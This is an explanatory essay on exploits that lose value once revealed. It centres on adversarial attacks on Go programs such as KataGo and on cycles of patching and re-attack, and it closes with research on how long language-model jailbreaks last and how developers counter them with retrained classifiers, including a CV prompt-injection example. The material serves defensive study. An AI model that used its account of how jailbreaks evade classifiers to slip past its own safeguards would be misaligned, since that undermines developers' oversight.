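# Exploits against AI systems that lose their value once revealed

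## What an exploit is and how revealing it can destroy its value

An exploit is a worked-out way of using a weakness in a system against that system. Many exploits work only while the defender is unaware of them. Once the defender learns of the weakness, they may fix it, and then the exploit is worth little or nothing. Its holder therefore can't easily show this advantage to anyone without losing it.

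In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, by four games to one, and a freely available program called KataGo is even stronger. Yet the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He used a trick he had learned. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The player lures the program into building a large ring of stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it before the program defends it.

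In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions showing this trick to the program's training. Pelrine had learned the trick by studying a computer attacker. By May 2023, the retrained KataGo was beating that attacker in 94% of games, according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*. A human who knew only the old version of the trick would presumably have done no better than the attacker.

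### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an opponent could use against it. Security specialists often define the word more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, adopts a definition in which a vulnerability lets someone violate a written or implied security policy. The Go trick fits that definition badly because Pelrine made only legal moves and did not break into any system, so the broader sense is more useful here.

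Knowing about a vulnerability is not enough to exploit it. Goohs, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations*, note that the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists nearly 200,000, while Metasploit, a library of ready-made attack code, holds a little over 2,000 exploits. Other libraries exist, so the ratio is rough, but most of the work clearly comes after someone finds a weakness, in developing a way to use it.

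A patch is any change that stops an exploit from working. In ordinary software, it is usually corrected code. For an AI system, it may also be a hard-coded rule or a new round of training. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix.

In AI, an adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular system, the victim, by provoking its mistakes. The computer attacker that Pelrine studied was one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it lost to human amateurs, even though it beat a program that beats professionals. A jailbreak is an input, sometimes just an oddly worded request, that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

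### The life of an exploit

Someone first has to search for a flaw. In the Go case, researchers trained a second program to do this by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. In ordinary software, the searchers range from lone hackers to governments, according to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018). Whoever discovers a flaw can tell the maker privately, publish it to put pressure on the maker, or keep it for use or sale.

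An exploit can lose its value while its holder waits. The system's maker may find the flaw during a security test, or an insider may reveal it. A routine update may even remove the vulnerable code by chance, which disables the exploit even if the flaw is still secret.

Hall and Rowe cite a study of 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 that found an average life of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted no more than 18 months. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated about three years for the longest-lived types of software they examined. They counted from the last major release before someone found the flaw, because they seldom knew when it had entered the code, so their figure may well be too low. Both numbers come from ordinary software and apply poorly to AI. Musser and colleagues point out that some organisations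 continually retrain their models on new data, so a vulnerability in such a model may disappear very soon.

Eventually the holder uses or demonstrates the exploit, but using it does not automatically alert the defender. An attack that shuts down a whole system is obvious within minutes, whereas spying can go undetected for a long time. One study that Hall and Rowe cite found zero-day attacks that ran for 19 days to 30 months before discovery, with an average of up to 312 days.

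The defender then has to recognise that an attack took place, work out which flaw the attacker used, write a patch, test that it does not open new holes, and send it out. Users still have to install the patch, which can take years. A patch for Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, was available in April 2014, when some 600,000 websites were at risk. Two months later only half of them had installed it, and a scan in January 2017 still found almost 200,000 vulnerable devices.

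After a patch, unpatched copies remain vulnerable, and even patched ones may be open to related exploits. Many exploits belong to a class of weakness, a family that shares one underlying fault. Microsoft once took about nine months from a flaw's first discovery to release a patch, and said it had wanted to find and stop similar attacks too. In Go, related attacks have been hard to eliminate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested several defences that stopped known attacks, then trained new attackers that beat every defended program, mostly with variants of the same ring trick.

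### When the secret ends and when the advantage does

An exploit can stop being secret because its holder shows it to someone, perhaps to impress a rival or warn the maker, or uses it in an attack that leaves traces. Someone else can also find the flaw independently. Two companies, for example, discovered Heartbleed within days of each other. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses the term "collision rate" for the share of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period.

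These routes call for different kinds of caution. Writers on the subject describe cyberweapons as both "single-use" and "perishable", and Hall and Rowe rightly separate the two ideas. A single-use exploit stops working once someone uses it, while a perishable one becomes less effective over time even if nobody does. An exploit can be both. Two probabilities capture the difference. Persistence is the chance that an exploit still works next period if its holder does not use it now, and stealth is the chance that it still works next period if its holder does use it now.

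A revealed exploit loses its value only if the defender understands what it has seen, is able to repair the flaw, and finishes the repair in time. If any of these conditions fails, the exploit keeps some or all of its value.

An adversary can know what a capability does without understanding it well enough to counter it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft could evade radar, and apparently fed it false information about how they did so. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

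A defender may also understand a flaw and leave it open. An attack on Windows known as Hot Potato combined three vulnerabilities, some of which Microsoft had known about since 2000. As of 2018 the company had not fixed them, on the grounds that doing so would break compatibility between versions of Windows. Cost and institutional inertia can also keep a defender from closing a flaw. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet military radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the United States could listen in. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept this because new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets and their air defence forces were likely to resist the change. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), concludes more generally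 that states are more willing to show a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt.

A repair protects a system only if it arrives before the exploit is next used. Wu's retraining of KataGo ran for months, too long to help during a Go match, which is over in an afternoon. News of a flaw can also be slow to reach the people who could fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that researchers often do not know where to send a report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Some flaws affect several companies' models, but a company that receives a report does not by default pass it on to the others.

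These conditions explain why some weapons remain useful after they are revealed and others do not. A tank still works after an army parades it. The enemy may buy anti-tank weapons in response, but that takes money and years, and the tank remains useful in the meantime. Someone who proves that they know a password by reading it aloud, however, tells its owner exactly what to change, and the owner can change it in a minute. A flaw in a cipher is closer to the password, since the cipher's users can switch to another one, although replacing it on every device may be slow. The American ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s was also vulnerable to disclosure. The United States kept it secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets did so, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

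### Why patching a trained model is different

People write ordinary programs line by line, so when one has a security flaw, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. Sometimes this closes an entire class of weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly built site passes them to its database, which runs them. David C describes the fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command.

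A neural network usually has no faulty line of code to correct. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and Musser and colleagues trace its vulnerabilities to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. David C gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. A job applicant might add invisible words to a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers cannot simply separate instructions from data, because the model processes both as a single piece of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

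That leaves the developer with less direct remedies, such as adding a rule. Before the ring trick, Wang and colleagues had found an attack that got KataGo to pass its turn too early and so lose on a technicality of computer scoring. They wrote a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attack stopped working. In light of this case, a Belfer Center paper's claim that attacks on AI are "not bugs in code that can be fixed" is too strong. But developers can write such a rule only when someone can specify exactly what the system must never do, which nobody can do for most weaknesses.

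Another remedy is to filter out inputs that resemble a known attack before they reach the model. David C is wary of filters that block particular phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

The developer can also retrain the model, as Wu did. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining may be expensive, may make the model worse at its ordinary work, and may not be feasible, so they expect developers will sometimes keep a model in use despite a known vulnerability and try to limit the damage.

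Developers can, however, patch a model without rebuilding all of it. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, left the original model untouched and trained only a short string of numbers that the developer places in front of every input. They first trained this prefix to imitate a safer model's answers, and then to favour those answers over the original model's. For one version of Llama 2, an openly available language model, the prefix added 0.003% to the model's size. It cut toxic output substantially, and it is small enough to send to customers between major releases. This is good evidence that a language model can be patched quickly and with few resources, but weaker evidence that the patch would hold against an opponent, because the toxicity test used a fixed collection of prompts and an attacker who studies the patched model can look for new ones.

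In ordinary software, a defender can often check whether a flaw is present without carrying out the attack. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this seems less true of machine-learning systems, and recommends that people who disclose a weakness in one make a greater effort to supply a working exploit. The most convincing evidence of the flaw is then the attack itself, which makes it harder to reveal the flaw without giving the attack away.

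### Hidden exploits as private information

Private information is knowledge relevant to how a conflict would go that one party has and the other lacks. A hidden exploit is a clear example. *Conceal or Reveal?* notes in its abstract that rivals who have not seen secret military capabilities are unaware of the real balance of power.

Both sides lose something by fighting, so if they agreed on how a fight would probably go, they could usually find a settlement that left each of them better off than fighting. But a party that expects to win because of a hidden exploit will demand more than its rival sees reason to concede. If it cannot prove its advantage without losing it, the two may fight even though both are rational.

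## How a Go exploit was found, patched and found again

KataGo learned Go by playing more than 50 million games against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running the network on positions that might follow. Each position it examines counts as one visit, and more visits mean stronger play. With a single visit, KataGo plays the network's choice, and the project page *Cyclic attack* puts it at the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version they attacked was stronger than any human when it used more than about 128 visits.

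KataGo seems hard to exploit because it trains by playing against itself. Any trick that beats it in training also gives it a loss to learn from, so the easy weaknesses should have disappeared long ago. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they later found.

### Searching for a weakness

KataGo is free to download, so the researchers could run their own copy, feed its network any position and read off the answer. They did not let the attacking program use the numbers inside the network. They kept the copy frozen, so KataGo never learned from the games it lost. Anyone who attacks a released program can likewise practise on a private copy for as long as they like, and the maker learns nothing from it.

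The attacking program, or adversary, began as a much smaller network with random settings. It played repeatedly against the frozen KataGo and trained only on its own moves. If it had also trained on KataGo's moves, it would have learned to imitate KataGo and become another good Go player instead of a specialist in beating it.

When a Go program looks ahead, it normally assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would, which doesn't help it find the opponent's mistakes. The adversary instead used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves in its search. It used only the raw network, since simulating KataGo's full search at every step would have taken far too much computation. This shortcut lost it some games, because it would put off capturing a trapped group that the raw network would not have rescued, and KataGo would then save the group by searching more deeply.

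An adversary that loses every game learns little, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo, which are still public, and moved it on to a stronger version once it won more than half its games. When it could beat the newest network, they raised KataGo's visits step by step, up to 131,072.

### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are hopelessly trapped and remove them before counting. The simpler rules that computers use skip this step, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player.

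The first attack that Wang and colleagues found relies on this difference. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few hopeless stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The scattered stones cancel much of KataGo's territory, so the adversary wins with its one corner. Playing with a single visit, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games in this way. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game.

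KataGo lost under the computer rules, which it had trained under and was set up to follow. The researchers had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. This weakens the argument that the rules are to blame because a human might well pass in the same position.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days' work by a single V100, a chip common in AI research. That was 0.13% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated had gone into KataGo. The attack weakened as soon as KataGo looked ahead a little, and at 32 visits it no longer worked.

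The hard-coded rule against early passing stopped the exploit, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched KataGo. But the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the best move is to pass, which the rule forbids. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to play on and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues discovered this when another adversary, which lost to the unpatched KataGo, learned to beat the patched one by repeatedly setting up these standoffs.

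### The ring attack

The researchers then repeated the search against the patched program and found what they call the cyclic attack, the ring trick that Pelrine later used by hand. The attack depends on the rule for capturing. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group.

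The adversary gets KataGo to build the ring by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary often needs 100 moves or more to close in on the ring and fill its liberties. For most of that time KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside it. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find the right move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

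Wu has suggested that the network gets rings wrong because it seems to estimate a group's safety by passing information along its connected stones. On a ring, the information comes back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe whatever its real situation. Wang and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by changing a single stone, which made almost no difference to the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions completely differently.

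The ring attack works even when KataGo searches. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is well above human strength, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the ordinary program and 95.7% against the one with the passing rule. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. More search helps, but it is hardly a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

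More search helped KataGo in one small test but not in another. An expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. The researchers then took five games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion at the critical point. It chose a losing move every time. An adversary trained against deeper search apparently learns to set deeper traps. When KataGo lost to this adversary with ten million visits, its last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in games where KataGo used 1,600 visits against an older adversary.

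This attack took much more compute than the pass attack, at 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later re-estimated KataGo's training compute, which lowered the share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about half as long, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs, an expert and a beginner

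The researchers next tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so their moves often differed from its predictions.

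Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, did far better by hand after studying the adversary's recorded games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a Go server, according to the project page *Human games*. His ring attack also succeeded in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

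Pelrine needed no access to these programs' networks while he played. Once he understood the idea, he could adapt it to opponents that the adversary had never played. Someone could therefore develop an attack on a public program and use it on a private one that shares the weakness. Other people, as well as the defender, can also learn an exploit from published game records.

Tony Wang, another of the researchers and a novice at Go, also beat the ring adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary, by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the ring adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The test slightly favoured the humans, because the adversary predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Even so, a program that wins nearly every game against KataGo but plays like a beginner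 against people must be exploiting something particular to KataGo.

### KataGo's retraining

Wang and colleagues gave Wu their game records. When Wu began the retraining in December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Wu spent several hours preparing these positions by hand. He included sets of positions with the same group but different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn which differences matter. Go players online then found other kinds of ring. Wu added those, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

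The original adversary soon stopped working, losing all 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it against the patched networks for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. According to *Early adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, the adversary now built its ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

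Tseng and colleagues next attacked the December 2023 network, which Wu had trained for a full year. The original adversary never beat it. They trained their next ring adversary against successive KataGo releases for several months, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its training, including what it inherited from earlier adversaries, took 13% as much computing as KataGo's. The new adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original had varied the shape, probably because Wu's training had narrowed the range of rings that worked.

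The team also found the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings. In this attack, KataGo places two stones where the adversary can immediately capture them. Ordinarily KataGo could then take one stone back, but Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that should have died then survives. *Positional adversarial training* walks through a game in which KataGo rated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24, then lost its lead by making two such gifts, at moves 344 and 366. The gifts are hard to explain because KataGo's network receives a marker for each move that the repetition rule forbids, and the exchange would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

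The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and took only 6% as much computing as KataGo's training. Its win rate dropped sharply against searches deeper than about 1,000 visits.

The researchers disclosed both attacks, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from them to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games. These drops come close to directly measuring how much value an exploit loses when its holder reveals it. Disclosure very probably caused the ring attack's decline, because the attack had beaten every KataGo network of the same design up to February and its win rate fell once the new positions entered training. The evidence that disclosure stopped the gift attack is weaker, because that attack was so closely fitted to one network that ordinary updates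 might have disabled it anyway. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the gift positions, yet the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network.

Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the ring adversary of May 2023, this time against the May 2024 network. After 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The ring in these games was larger and longer than before. The adversary's training, including all earlier runs, used 9% as much computing as KataGo's.

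Pelrine tried to repeat all three attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He managed the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He thinks the hard part is making the gift look just attractive enough. If there are better moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those, but if there are none, it searches the area closely and avoids the trap. The ring with the fixed inner shape took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The latest version was therefore the easiest of the three to copy, so the patches had not made the trick steadily harder for people.

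### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, so a larger share might have worked better. Wu was also trying to keep KataGo strong in normal games, while Tseng and colleagues cared more about resistance to attack and accepted some loss of strength to get it. They began with the unpatched 2022 network and had it play 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the ring adversary and the rest against itself. Once the network stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat it. They went through this cycle nine times.

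In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it hardly ever reached 100%, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. The adversary's rings changed from round to round. Some had a large group inside and some a tiny one, and in some rounds the adversary claimed an area first and let KataGo invade it. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less afresh.

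The ninth-round program could beat the original adversary and all those it had trained against. The researchers then trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversary's total training came to 26% of the program's. Without further training, it also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had learned from Wu's positions instead.

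A real attacker would not usually have copies of the defender's program from every stage of its patching. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against only the finished ninth-round program. They started it from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that had not yet discovered rings, but it still discovered them. They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. At the crucial moment KataGo could save its ring by capturing one of these stones, but it connects two of its own groups instead, which fills the ring's second-to-last liberty. The atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits with only 5% of the program's computing.

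The nine rounds still gave some protection. At 4,096 visits the atari adversary won only 4% of games. Another new adversary, which opened by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Training for both had stalled by then. That might mean that a new attack on the deeper-searching program would take a great deal of compute, but this is uncertain because the original ring adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to win.

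The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. When both programs used 4,096 visits, the unpatched 2022 network beat the ninth-round program in 66% of games. The attacker's computing matters as much as its win rate, because anyone can beat a program by training a better one, and any program will win about half its games against a copy of itself. A high win rate suggests a weakness when the winner needed little computing or plays badly against everyone else.

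### A different kind of network

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups. A vision transformer divides the board into patches and shares information among all of them at every stage, so it can relate distant parts of the ring as easily as near ones. It should therefore avoid the problem if convolution was the cause.

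Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch. They estimate that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals, according to the project page *Vision transformer*.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and this was the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs. The transformer misjudged rings even on a small 11 by 11 board. In one position where black was winning, it gave white a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

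The adversary's whole training used 4.67 times as much computing as the transformer's, mostly because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, far less than KataGo. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total. The experiment is good evidence that transformers share the weakness, but it does not show that a transformer trained as long as KataGo could be beaten with as little computing.

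### Why the weakness keeps coming back

The transformer result makes it very unlikely that convolution is the cause. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. The adversary they had trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the adversary was evidently not exploiting a quirk of transformers. The researchers leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite ResTNet, another group's 2024 hybrid of the two designs, which handled ring positions better than a plain convolutional network but still got some wrong.

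Tseng and colleagues call self-play training a likely remaining candidate for the cause of the weakness. A program that plays only itself always meets an opponent with the same strengths and mistakes. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither is punished for misjudging one, and rings seldom come up in normal games. The training records of the transformer and the small convolutional network fit this idea. Both became vulnerable to ring attacks early on, and further self-play made them stronger at Go but no less vulnerable.

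But nobody in these experiments trained a strong Go program without self-play and then attacked it, so the case against self-play rests on ruling out one rival explanation. Self-play also can't be the full explanation. In the nine-round experiment, almost a fifth of the training games were against an opponent that punished the mistake, and the network still failed to learn a general rule about rings. Perhaps earlier training had already fixed a method for judging groups that further training could only adjust case by case. Or the cause may be how neural networks learn more generally, which Tseng and colleagues also consider possible.

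Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals on a position with a ring and on almost the same position without one. The differences were clearest in a few parts of the network's 26th layer. Wu's retraining had changed those parts in a similar way to breaking the ring. This suggests that the patch changed the part of the network that was misjudging rings, although later adversaries found rings that the network still misjudged.

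Other training methods may do better. Some train a program against a population of varied opponents, and others are designed to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such methods have produced strong programs for poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Both research teams recommend trying them on Go.

### Closing an exploit and closing a class of weakness

Wu's retraining fixed one exploit after another, but new attacks on the same weakness kept succeeding against both the retrained system and the nine-round defence.

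Hand-made training positions can be enough when a weakness is narrow. KataGo played a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger badly until Wu added many variations of it to the training. The vision transformer had not trained on those positions, and Ryan Li, one of its professional opponents, used the Flying Dagger to gain an early advantage and won. In the rematch he agreed to avoid that opening, and the transformer won. An opening takes place in one corner and follows a limited number of sequences, so a developer can cover most of them. A ring can have almost any size, place or contents, and training on some rings has so far left programs vulnerable to others.

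Tseng and colleagues report the attacks on a common scale, with the adversary always using 600 visits:

| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Attacker's computing as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, unpatched | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, unpatched | Original ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
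| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth-round program | Final ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round program | Final ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
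| Ninth-round program | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Ninth-round program | Opening passes, then ring | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Results are comparable only at the same number of visits, and even then only roughly, because the programs differ in strength. At 4,096 visits, the original ring attack won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo, and the best attack on each patched version won between 47% and 75%. The patches therefore lowered attackers' win rates, but each patched version, though far stronger than any human, still lost about half its games or more to an opponent that plays like a beginner.

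The patches also made the attack take more computing. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 3,671 GPU-days in all, about two-thirds more than the original adversary, and it won less often at the same setting. As a share of the computing used to train KataGo, this was no higher than before, but only because KataGo's own training had almost doubled in the meantime. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days, for the last step.

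These results stop at May 2024, when the KataGo project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network. Tseng and colleagues did not test this type, so their figures may not hold for later versions. They think a full defence may be possible if someone can train a program against a large enough variety of attacks.

The main obstacle to that is the computing required. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the defending side's 282. Most of the computing goes into finding an attack, and learning to stop a known one takes little. A defender who receives a working exploit can therefore skip the search, which is why disclosure ruined particular Go exploits so quickly. A defender who wants to close the whole class has to repeat the search many times. The attacker's method kept working after every disclosure. Wang and colleagues published it along with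 their code, and it later produced a successful attack on every defended program that Tseng and colleagues tested. Someone with such a method and enough computing can replace a lost exploit, and might even give one away to prove that they can find more.

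## How long jailbreaks last after developers learn of them

Old downloaded copies of KataGo remain vulnerable to old attacks, but companies that sell access to a language model usually run it on their own servers. They can read users' prompts, put a filter in front of the model and change that filter for all users at once, so a jailbreak can stop working much sooner than a Go exploit. It is hard to measure how much sooner, because the best evidence would come from the companies' traffic, and privacy restrictions keep outsiders from using it, as Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Most public evidence comes from experiments and from bounty programmes, which pay people to find jailbreaks.

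### From a report to a repair

A developer may learn of a jailbreak from someone's report or from its own checks for harmful answers. These checks often run only after the user has received the answer, because a thorough check can be too slow or too expensive to run while the model is writing. The first person to use a new jailbreak may therefore get the answer they wanted.

The developer then collects examples of the jailbreak and has another language model write variants that apply the same trick to other harmful requests. The developer uses these and harmless prompts to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that decides which prompts to block. The developer can also retrain the main model, but Piet and colleagues say that a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. They say developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

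*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a repair works when the developer has seen very few examples. It used six known types of jailbreak, including gradual escalation over a conversation and requests written in code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, with a freely available classifier screening the prompts. In the hardest test, the defender saw only one successful example of each type. Another model then made 1,000 attempts to write variants for each type.

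The researchers compared five ways of using this material, and retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each type of attack, it cut the success rate of new prompts of the same types by 99.6% on average. The researchers also tested altered versions of each attack that the defender never saw, some with an extra layer of disguise. Retraining cut their success rate by 93.6%. Another method had a language model write text patterns for a filter to look for. With one example per type, this method cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse on the altered versions, as one would expect of a filter that depends on wording.

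When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, counting both original and altered ones. When it also trained on generated variants, with 1,000 attempts to generate them per attack type, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Peng and colleagues tested the methods on harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. All five methods made the system refuse more of these prompts, by a margin they considered acceptable, and retraining the classifier added the fewest refusals. This result probably makes retraining look better than it is, because the classifier had trained on other harmless WildChat prompts and may partly have learned to recognize prompts from that collection.

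Unlike the Go researchers, Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance and did not search for new prompts that would beat the retrained classifier. They accept that attackers who know how the repair works might design prompts to evade it. They note that quick repair helps most when an attacker needs to use the model for a long time to do damage. If a single answer is enough, the harm occurs before the developer has an example to learn from.

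### Why weekly retraining can keep up

Piet and colleagues looked at a longer period, using about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on them. All were texts into which a user could insert any harmful request.

The researchers trained a classifier on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they set it to flag only one harmless prompt in a thousand, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period.

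The researchers then retrained the classifier every week without any new human labels. The classifier labeled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the researchers added those prompts to its training data as if every label were right. At the same rate of false alarms, it now missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks. It did no better when trained on correct human labels for every prompt.

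Training the classifier on its own labels worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A classifier trained on March's prompts, for example, would give April's jailbreaks slightly lower scores but still label nearly all of them correctly. After training on April's prompts, it could do the same for May's. If the jailbreaks had changed abruptly, the classifier would have labelled the new ones harmless and then trained on those wrong labels.

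Piet and colleagues found signs of that limit when they started with one week of human-labelled prompts instead of a month. At three false alarms per thousand harmless prompts, the classifier caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly, barely more than the 95.5% it caught without retraining. When retrained with human labels, it caught 99.8% on either schedule.

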